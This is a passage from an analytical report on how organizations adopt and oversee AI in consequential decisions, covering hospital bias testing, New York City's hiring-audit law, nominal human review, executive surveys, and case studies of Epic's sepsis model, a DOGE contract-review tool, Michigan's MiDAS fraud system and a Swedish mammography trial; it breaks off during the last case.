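A hospital's failure to test a model is decoupling only if the hospital claimed to test. But nearly all of these hospitals had formal arrangements for overseeing AI. In 2024, two-thirds had a committee or task force for predictive AI, and only 3% reported that nobody on the survey's list was accountable for evaluating it. Even so, only 57% tested all or most of their models for bias. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong described her earlier interviews with leaders at 13 academic medical centers. Oversight ranged from a standing committee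 that reviewed every tool to a single person who decided. Hospitals with either arrangement could truthfully report that someone was accountable.

Many of the models came with software that the hospitals already had, which looks a lot like solution-driven adoption. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using the leading vendor of electronic health records used predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Bigger hospitals tend to use that vendor, but Richwine, Everson and Nong still found a gap of 21 percentage points in the 2025 survey after allowing for size, ownership and finances (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026).

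The evidence is mixed on whether hospitals that took what their vendor offered were more likely to skip the tests. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models tested more often, probably because building and testing take the same skills. But hospitals with the leading vendor were also more likely than others to report local tests. Local tests matter most for bought models such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed much worse in an outside test than its vendor had reported.

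A lack of money is a simpler explanation for limited testing than a wish to keep up appearances. Hospitals with higher profit margins tested their AI more, and Nong wants policymakers to help poorer hospitals. A hospital with a sincere committee but no statistician would look the same as one that set up its committee for show, and its patients would be exposed to the same errors. The sincere hospital needs a statistician, however, and an inspector would help only patients at the other one.

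Nong does not think the findings point to major clinical dangers, because hospitals have legal teams and quality staff overseeing treatment. She worries more about billing and scheduling. If a model predicts certain patients will miss appointments, the clinic may double-book them, and those who turn up get five minutes with the doctor. Hospitals were less likely to report local tests when they used models for billing than when they used them for inpatient risk. Billing was also the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% of hospitals using models in 2023 to 61% in 2024.

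### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring software makes decoupling easier to observe because employers must publish the results of bias audits. *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates about the tool.

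The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, then

impact ratio for women = 30% / 40% = 0.75

A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a warning, but the law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

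Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers, from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

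The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score alone determines the decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer that believes its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can choose to post nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that uses no AI or one that is ignoring the law.

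The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, was not much better at telling them apart. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints.

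The comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, explains part of the gap. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Applicants often do not know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

New York City's own government has a similar problem. Another state audit found that it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, August 2026).

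### When human review is nominal

Employers can stay outside New York's law by having a person weigh the score, and many other safeguards also depend on a human reviewer, who may do very little. When review is nominal, the organization claims that a person decides, but in practice the software does. Elsayed lists the reverse case, a firm that advertises a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work.

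Lack of time is often enough to turn human review into a formality. Suppose a benefits office asks each caseworker to approve 140 automated decisions in a seven-hour day, which allows three minutes per case. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, then to keep up, a caseworker must approve four files unread for each one read in full. Managers may never tell anyone to skip the reading, and the written procedure will still require it.

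A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the information needed to judge a model's output. A nurse who sees only "urgency: low" on a screen can't tell whether the model missed the patient's chest pain or took it into account. Her agreement adds nothing, since she has no evidence of her own. If she examines the patient before seeing the score, a disagreement can point to a mistake by her or the model.

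Other reviewers have the time and the evidence but can't freely act on what they see. They may need a supervisor's approval or a written justification to override the software, while agreeing with it takes one click. A caseworker is also blamed personally for a wrong override, but is considered to have followed procedure after accepting a wrong recommendation.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review covers information and authority, but neither is worth much to a caseworker with three minutes per file.

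A review process that catches no errors can still be useful to the organization. After a failure, managers can point to the signature on every file as evidence that they followed a sensible procedure, as with the economists' unread analyses. They therefore have little reason to find out whether the review works.

Finding out is not hard. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of decisions they change, so

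share of errors caught ≤ decisions changed / errors made

Suppose a triage model wrongly puts 100 patients a year in the slow queue. If nurses move only ten patients a year out of that queue, they have caught at most 10% of the errors, and less if some of the ten belonged there. A hospital that doesn't know the model's error rate can add practice cases with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the nurses correct.

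### When rules adopted for show become real

Someone who favors formal rules could accept all of this and still think empty ones are worth having. An organization that sets up a committee for show has to appoint people to it, and some of them will take the job seriously. Outsiders can also hold the organization to what it has published. On this view, a decoupled safeguard may later become a working one.

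The hospital survey offers some support for this argument. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of user hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that tested at least some models barely changed, from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. So the improvement came mainly from hospitals that had been testing a few models and went on to test most of them, as the argument predicts. There is little sign that hospitals with no testing had started.

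However, a one-year change in a voluntary survey isn't strong evidence. Hospitals report on themselves, and the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. As executives learn that regulators expect local testing, more of them may say they do it. The comptroller's check of New York's enforcement found 17 problems where the original review had found one, and nobody has checked the hospitals' answers in the same way.

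Companies' exaggerated claims about AI have become less likely to come true. Ju suggests that managers may excuse exaggeration as a way to attract the money that will make their claims true. This might have worked before 2019, when companies' talk about AI predicted later hiring, but Li's results since then give that excuse little support.

New York's written law at least gave the comptroller a standard to audit against. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The simplest way to check whether the department has done so would be to repeat the comparison with a new set of companies. If the department is now really enforcing the law, it and the auditors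 should find roughly the same problems.

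## What surveys say about motives for adopting AI

Audit reports and job records can show whether a firm did what it promised about AI, but they seldom show why it wanted AI. Consulting firms, technology companies and central banks have asked thousands of decision-makers for their reasons. It is hard to estimate from the answers what share of adoption started from the technology, partly because the surveys count adoption in very different ways.

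### Counting adopters

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. When it widened its AI question in November 2025 from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick et al., St. Louis Fed, 2026). The 7% that Castellacci cites for the old wording dates from early 2025, so comparing it with the 17% overstates the effect of the change.

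The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. Bick and colleagues found that about five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. They applied that ratio to the US figure for use in production in early 2025 and estimated that 34% of US firms would have counted as adopters by the European survey's definition. The new Census question yields only half that share. Bick and colleagues suspect that a single general question misses uses that a list of technologies would bring to mind.

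Adoption rates also depend on whether a survey counts firms equally or weights them by employment. If a town had nine shops of ten people each and one hospital with 910 staff, and only the hospital used AI, the adoption rate would be 10% of firms but 91% when weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports national rates of 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employment for the winter of 2025–26.

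Surveys of individuals give even higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of American workers were using generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with the help of central banks. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) analyzes McKinsey's annual survey, which drew 1,719 people in 97 countries.

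| Source | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording, late 2025 | Firm uses AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording, late 2025 | Firm uses AI in any business function | 17% |
| Allen | Worker uses generative AI for work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executive reports that the firm uses AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondent reports regular use in at least one function | 89% |

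Of these surveys, only the Census Bureau's is designed to represent all American businesses, most of which are small. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use rates of 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, and the second-quarter rate was just over 21%, according to TechInformed. Skewed samples are a bigger problem than small ones. One executive survey mentioned in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) had about 750 respondents. If they were a random sample, the result would usually be within four points of the truth. But people whose firms use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that bias.

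The high figures include a lot of light use. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the most common application was generating text, and the executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, but this is weak evidence of poor fit. If staff used AI as little as their executives and it saved them a quarter of that time, the gain would be about 1% of a 40-hour week, which few firms could detect in their sales per employee. Light use also means that the "69% of firms" figure covers many uses that nobody had to justify with a business case, and very few that play an important role in decisions.

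### Reasons given on a form

Official surveys rarely ask firms why they adopted AI. Castellacci notes that the French survey, for example, covers the business functions that use AI but not firms' objectives for using it.

In 2019 the Census Bureau asked businesses why they had adopted AI between 2016 and 2018. According to TechInformed, the most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of processes, upgrade outdated processes, automate tasks and expand the range of goods or services. These all sound like responses to problems that existed before the purchase, but both versions of the hypothetical hospital could give the same answer, as they could on the federal inventory form.

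Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared such answers with what later happened in each industry. Productivity later grew relatively faster in industries where expanding the range of products had been a relatively strong motive. Labor's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly where automation had been the motive. They found no clear link for most motives, and they call the relationship "murky".

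One explanation is that firms gave a respectable reason that had little to do with their decision. Another is that AI was too rare to affect industry-wide statistics, since fewer than 6% of US firms used it in 2018. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* gives an explanation closer to the second, that early adopters may have met some of their goals but the data are too coarse to tell. The study therefore can't show that the stated motives were insincere.

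McKinsey's question about objectives has the same weakness. About 80% of respondents whose organizations use AI said they were pursuing efficiency, and roughly half of them also named growth or innovation. "Efficiency" is too broad to identify the problem a company wanted to solve, and hardly anyone would deny wanting it. The 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their operating profit, and with significant value, were more likely to be pursuing growth or innovation as well. They were also twice as likely as others to report a defined process for measuring what AI achieves. This is consistent with the idea that adopters with a measurable goal do better, but the group had only 92 respondents, and a company that already makes money from AI has more reason to measure it.

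### The fear of falling behind

The survey result that seems most directly relevant to motive comes from IBM (2025), which surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries with the research firm Oxford Economics. Of these, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value those technologies bring. This is the share of executives who make some investments this way, so it doesn't show that about two-thirds of AI projects lack a purpose.

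The 64% is a share of chief executives, and the important word in the question is "some". To get a share of purchases, one would also need to know how often these executives buy this way:

share of purchases = share of companies that do this × share of their purchases made this way

IBM did not ask how often the 64% buy before they understand the value, so the survey does not show what share of all purchases are made this way. Suppose that all companies make the same number of purchases and that the other 36% never buy this way. The share would be about 6% if the 64% did so for one purchase in ten, and 32% if they did so for half of their purchases.

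The question also covered technologies in general, not only AI. And not knowing a technology's value is different from having no problem for it to solve. A hospital may want to cut its median wait to 45 minutes without knowing whether a triage model will help. That is normal before a pilot, and buying a small trial is a sensible way to proceed.

In the same survey, 65% of the chief executives said that their organizations choose AI uses on the basis of return on investment. If 64% gave one answer and 65% gave the other, then at least

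64% + 65% − 100% = 29%

gave both. So many executives who buy some technologies out of fear also pick AI projects by their expected return, at least as they see it. They may treat a few early bets differently from the rest of the budget, or the return may be a number that someone works out after the decision. Half of the sample also said that the pace of recent investment had left them with disconnected, piecemeal technology, which is what one would expect if purchases often ran ahead of needs, though rapid buying for good reasons could cause it too.

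People usually underreport behavior that makes them look careless, so the true share might be higher than 64%. However, this admission was not very embarrassing. The full report, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), presents the figure in a chapter that urges leaders to make courage their core. Only 37% accepted the blunter statement that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. IBM sells both AI and advice about AI, so it also has an interest in both sides of the question. One chapter tells executives to ignore the fear of missing out, while the foreword warns that leaders who aren't using AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete".

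The list experiment is a standard survey method for questions that people may not answer honestly. Half the executives would see four innocuous statements and report only how many are true of their company. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "We chose our most recent AI system before deciding what to use it for." If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the companies would have done so, and no executive would have had to admit it individually. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about nine points, compared with two for a direct question. Because the fifth statement covers only the most recent system, the result would estimate the share of purchases made this way, not the share of companies that have ever made one.

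### Expected returns

IBM's 2025 survey also found that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years. The other 75% were not all failures, since some were new and others may have earned a return that fell short of an inflated forecast.

Mills (2026), in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, reports that 2,005 executives estimated that 49% of recent AI initiatives had delivered their expected value. This is about double the 2025 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because Genpact asked about "business value" rather than return on investment, covered initiatives funded in the past two years, and surveyed different executives. Genpact also sells AI-based business services and sponsored a *Newsweek* webinar that the magazine advertised above the article. Only 15% of its respondents said they had fully connected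 their AI investments to profit-and-loss results, so most of the estimates behind the 49% must be fairly rough.

Expectations of AI also change. In 2024, 49% of the chief executives IBM surveyed expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. When IBM asked in 2026, 10% said that advanced AI was primarily driving growth, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). A company that bought AI for growth and got faster paperwork would count as a disappointment in a survey about expected returns, but it might well answer "efficiency" if asked about its objectives today. Reasons collected after the purchase may therefore describe what the tool turned out to be good for instead of why the company bought it.

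None of these figures measures how well a system fits its task. A system that rejects applicants at low cost can earn its expected return, while a triage model that saves lives may never recover its cost.

### Orders from the top

More recent surveys suggest that much of the pressure on the people who install AI comes from inside their own companies. In June, IBM (2026) published a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, 80% of whom reported AI transformation mandates driven by the chief executive. IBM asked chief executives about fear in 2025 and technology executives about mandates in 2026, so the two results don't show a trend.

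A mandate to adopt AI isn't always solution-driven. A chief executive who orders a department to cut claims processing from ten days to three, and suggests AI as the means, is starting from a problem. An order to "transform with AI" is solution-driven, because it fixes the technology and leaves the department to find a use. IBM's 80% figure doesn't separate the two, but it suggests that mimetic pressure on a chief executive may reach everyone else as an instruction. That may help explain why reported motives differ between levels of a company.

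Some companies now reward employees directly for using AI. Tinkoff and colleagues list considering AI use in performance reviews among the practices that set the most successful adopters apart. For staff in such a company, using the tool becomes a goal in itself, whatever problem the company first meant it to solve.

In the June survey, 77% of technology executives said that adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it, and 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. They have an incentive to say so, because it explains past trouble and supports a request for money, and IBM sells tools for controlling AI. Still, if technology executives don't know what their colleagues have deployed, they can't know why, which is a problem for every survey in this section.

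In another IBM survey, of 1,667 executives in charge of AI, 96% of a group that IBM classified as high-impact reported cutting or ending the funding of projects that disappoint, but only 46% of the others did, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Only 18% of all respondents had full control over AI investment. If these answers are roughly right, a poor match often survives because the person who can see it can't cancel it. However, IBM sorted companies by their results before comparing their habits, so the gap between the two groups may partly reflect the sorting.

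### How far organizations let AI act alone

A badly matched system does more harm if nobody has to approve what it does. TCS (2026), an Indian IT services company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders at organizations with at least $500 million in revenue and announced in November that "just 10% let AI act without human oversight". That figure covers only those that let AI agents carry out decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". It would exclude an insurer whose agent settles small claims by itself and does nothing else.

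*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), published the same month, describes a survey of 3,600 managers at companies of similar size that seems to contradict this. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems can act within set rules without routine review, or can complete whole processes without approval. This group would include the insurer, but also a company whose software sorts invoices by a fixed rule, because one of the five kinds was robotic process automation, which often involves no judgment.

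The surveys also differ in who answered. TCS asked senior leaders about the whole organization, while the 3,600 managers described their own teams and may know more about daily practice. HFS Research, working with Genpact, also surveyed senior people, and its result is closer to that of TCS. Nearly 80% of the 545 executives kept AI agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions.

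Formal approval may mean little in practice. In the survey Pogorelec describes, 45% of managers believed that their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable, and 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. If that is common, some of the organizations that require approval review AI output in name only, as happens in other settings, and the TCS figure understates how often AI effectively decides. No survey here separated consequential decisions from the rest, so an agent that reorders printer paper without approval counts the same as one that stops a benefit payment.

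### What engineers told RAND

Executives have more reason to describe their decisions as purposeful than the engineers who build the systems do. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed*, by James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry (RAND, 2024), draws on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers and identifies five leading causes of failure. One is that organizations focused more on using the latest technology than on solving real problems for the intended users. No other survey evidence comes closer to describing solution-driven adoption.

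Another of the five was that people in the business misunderstood, or failed to communicate, the problem that AI was supposed to solve. This is easy to confuse with starting from the technology, but the remedies differ. If somebody had a real problem and the engineers built a tool for the wrong one, a better conversation at the start might have saved the project, whereas a project that started from the technology may have had no problem to communicate.

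The interviews are limited as evidence on motive. Engineers see the project after someone else has approved it, and they may find it easier to blame managers than their own models. More importantly, RAND asked about failure, so projects that began with an interesting tool and ended well would not come up. The finding therefore doesn't show how common it is to start from the technology, or whether doing so makes failure more likely.

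The interviews are also older, from a time when many AI projects meant spending months building a custom model. A team can now try a general model on a new task in an afternoon, which makes it easier to start a project without a problem to solve and to abandon it.

### How much adoption is solution-driven

No survey establishes what percentage of AI purchases are made this way. The 64% figure comes closest, but it could correspond to anywhere from a few percent of purchases to more than half, depending on how often each company buys this way and how many executives didn't admit to it. The 80% figure for chief executive mandates includes mandates with a clear goal. The roughly 80% who name efficiency as an objective include companies that chose that objective after buying AI.

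The evidence does support a weaker claim, that large companies commonly buy some of their technology before its value is clear. Nearly two-thirds of the chief executives in one large sample acknowledged doing this, and engineers describe something similar. The European experiment is also consistent with the claim, since firms planned to spend more on AI after hearing how many domestic peers had invested. These sources have different biases, so their agreement strengthens the claim somewhat. But the samples consist mostly of large private companies, with few or no hospitals and public agencies.

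The first premise, that much adoption starts from the technology or from imitation, is therefore plausible if it means that most large companies sometimes adopt AI this way. The surveys neither support nor refute the stronger claim that most adoption starts this way.

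## Five cases of AI in consequential decisions

Surveys record motives after the purchase, when the reasons may have changed. For a few well-documented systems, audits, trial reports and press investigations can be used to reconstruct the order of events, including who proposed the tool, what problem anyone had written down by then, and whether anyone tested it where it would be used. These sources also show what happened next and who could correct it. The five cases below come from US hospitals, a breast screening program, a benefits agency and a government contracting office.

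### A sepsis model that came with the record software

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics help, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from data already in the record.

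Hospitals had a sepsis problem long before Epic proposed its prediction tool. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, so a hospital could want a better score as well as fewer deaths. Some hospitals also had a financial reason to adopt the tool. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarizes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another vendor's sepsis model or one of their own. Even by Epic's account, a hospital needed a sepsis model to get the money, whether or not the model worked.

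Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They used a standard measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A coin toss gets 0.5. Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, so

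sepsis cases caught = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

share of alerts that were correct = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely treatment. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient the model might have helped.

Much of the gap comes from what Epic trained the model to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way is counted as correct when it flags a patient whose doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

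Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. The criticism is fair, but it also means Epic did not expect the model to fit a hospital as delivered. Many hospitals skip local tests.

Hospital staff could at least turn the sepsis alerts off. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

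MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, got a better result with more preparation. Slides posted by the Ohio Hospital Association (2021) show that MetroHealth formed a committee of specialists in infectious disease, pharmacy, emergency medicine and informatics, then ran the model in the background to validate it. It then ran a randomized test with 598 emergency patients. Staff received alerts for 285 of them, and the hospital silenced the alerts for the other 313, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

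The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, versus 22.5 in the other group. MetroHealth credited "Epic AI" in the headline of its announcement, but the hospital had also set up automatic messages to a pharmacist, so the trial can't separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's.

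Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without checking could therefore miss many cases that a lower one would catch. The second version still raised 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

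Those four systems tested the new version after switching it on. They couldn't run both versions silently because clinicians depended on the alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, was able to run the second version for more than five months without showing anyone the scores, before considering clinical use. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. Under one definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered a lactic acid test, which is often an early sign that staff suspect sepsis. The second version therefore seems to have a milder form of the original's weakness.

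More than 100 health care organizations were still running the original model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, and they did not all have the same motive. In the MetroHealth slides, the presenters start with how the hospital could do better on sepsis and then turn to Epic's model, but they put that account together after the decision. A hospital that switched on a free model because it was available, or to earn a payment, was closer to solution-driven adoption. Nobody outside Epic and its customers can say how many hospitals did this.

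### Contracts to cancel at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, had about 76,000 contracts by its own count. On March 17, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The next day he wrote a tool to review the contracts, according to the news organization ProPublica, which examined the code in 2025.

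The tool used language models to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. Lavingia told ProPublica that a manual review was impossible because there were 90,000 contracts. If a person needed half an hour for each and worked 176 hours in the month, the review would have taken

90,000 × 0.5 / 176 ≈ 256 people

That is a lot of people to borrow at short notice, but it may not be too many for a large department. That comparison would have shown whether the tool was worth using.

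The tool made basic mistakes. The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to 'munch' Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims* says it processed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or three or four pages, so it may have missed details that show what a contract is for. ProPublica reported that the models were outdated and inexpensive, and that they made up the size of some contracts. Lavingia had instructed them to cancel anything not "directly supporting patient care", and they labeled a contract for internet connections munchable, although a hospital can hardly treat patients without one. Better models would have avoided some of these errors, but they would still have had to guess which services a hospital can do without, because Lavingia was new to the department and could not tell them.

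Lavingia finished the first version on his second day, which left no time for a trial. "I'm sure mistakes were made," he told ProPublica.

It is less clear how much damage the tool did. The Independent attributes hundreds of cancellations to it, while ProPublica describes it as a way to identify contracts for possible cancellation. The two accounts differ on how much VA staff decided for themselves, which determines whether the tool had a consequential role in the decisions. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described the review to ProPublica as a "commonsense precedent". Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's stonewalling gave no confidence that anyone had done the work needed to show that the canceled contracts were wasteful. Staff who knew the contracts were best placed to correct the tool, but there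 is no public count of how often they overruled it.

The motive may have been to find a method for an existing task, or the technology may have come before the problem. The second reading is somewhat more convincing. The order to review contracts came before the tool, but it did not define a wasteful contract. Lavingia wrote a definition himself, in his instructions to the language models, after he had settled on using them. Without a definition, nobody could have checked whether any method was working. There is no sign of imitation, and Kasperowicz said that, as far as the department knew, nobody had done such a review before.

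### Michigan's search for unemployment fraud

In March 2011 Michigan's auditor general reported that mistakes and fraud had cost an estimated $260 million while the state's unemployment agency was swamped with claims during the recession, according to Michigan Public (2011). That July the state hired a contractor to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which went live in October 2013. MiDAS mostly used fixed rules rather than what people would now call AI, but it decided who had committed fraud.

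Four months is a short time for a $47 million contract, so the agency had probably planned to replace its 30-year-old software anyway. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of canceled government systems by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, reports that up to $69.5 million in federal funding was available and that officials described the project as modernization. Still, the agency had a measured loss on record before it signed, which most adopters cannot show.

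MiDAS wrongly accused people of fraud because it spread their quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but claimants reported them by the week, and the system compared the weekly average with what the claimant had reported. Suppose a worker earned $650 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The system would calculate earnings of $300 a week for all thirteen weeks, so the worker would appear to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

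assumed weekly wage = 6 × $650 / 13 = $300

The system would then treat the worker as having hidden $300 in each week of unemployment. It sent a notice to an account on the agency's website instead of to the person's own email address, and if nobody replied within ten days, it issued a fraud finding. The penalty was four times the overpayment, on top of repayment. Someone accused of taking $2,000 too much owed $10,000. No other state charged a penalty of more than 150% of the overpayment.

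Michigan designed MiDAS to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). Redden and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tested the system before launch, and no impact assessment from before or after it. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, and that 93% of the flagged cases the state reviewed were wrong.

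Staff had some part in a second group of about 28,000 cases. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Staff may have roughly halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged the worker's quarterly wages, and staff who worked from the averaged figures could not see the mistake. If the same share of the remaining cases was wrong, about 13,300 people in this group were wrongly accused, in addition to the roughly 20,000 in the fully automated cases. Redden and colleagues put the total at 40,000.

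People with the best evidence of an error struggled to get it to the agency. Redden and colleagues report that 96% of callers couldn't get through. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give the accused proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes.

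Meanwhile, the agency's own measures looked good. It answered claims faster with less staff time, and its penalty account grew from $3.1 million in the 2010–11 fiscal year to $68.8 million in September 2014. False accusations brought in money just as true ones did, so errors made the system appear to work better. The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, under pressure from a federal lawsuit and the US Department of Labor.

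MiDAS is a fair counterexample to the idea that having a stated problem protects an adopter. The problem was real, but it was described so loosely that it covered both accidental overpayment and fraud. The 2011 audit had found thousands of cases in which the state had overpaid people by accident, which calls for better checks before payment. MiDAS paid first and then pursued the claimants for fraud.

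### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's national screening program normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, and some cancers still appear between screening rounds. The MASAI trial, led from Lund University, tested whether AI software could reduce radiologists' reading workload without increasing the number of these "interval cancers".

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI system scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. Reading work fell by 44%, which implies a rough figure for how often two people still looked:

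readings per woman = 2 × (1 − 0.44) = 1.12

so about 12% of the scans went to a second reader, ignoring the time spent discussing unclear cases.

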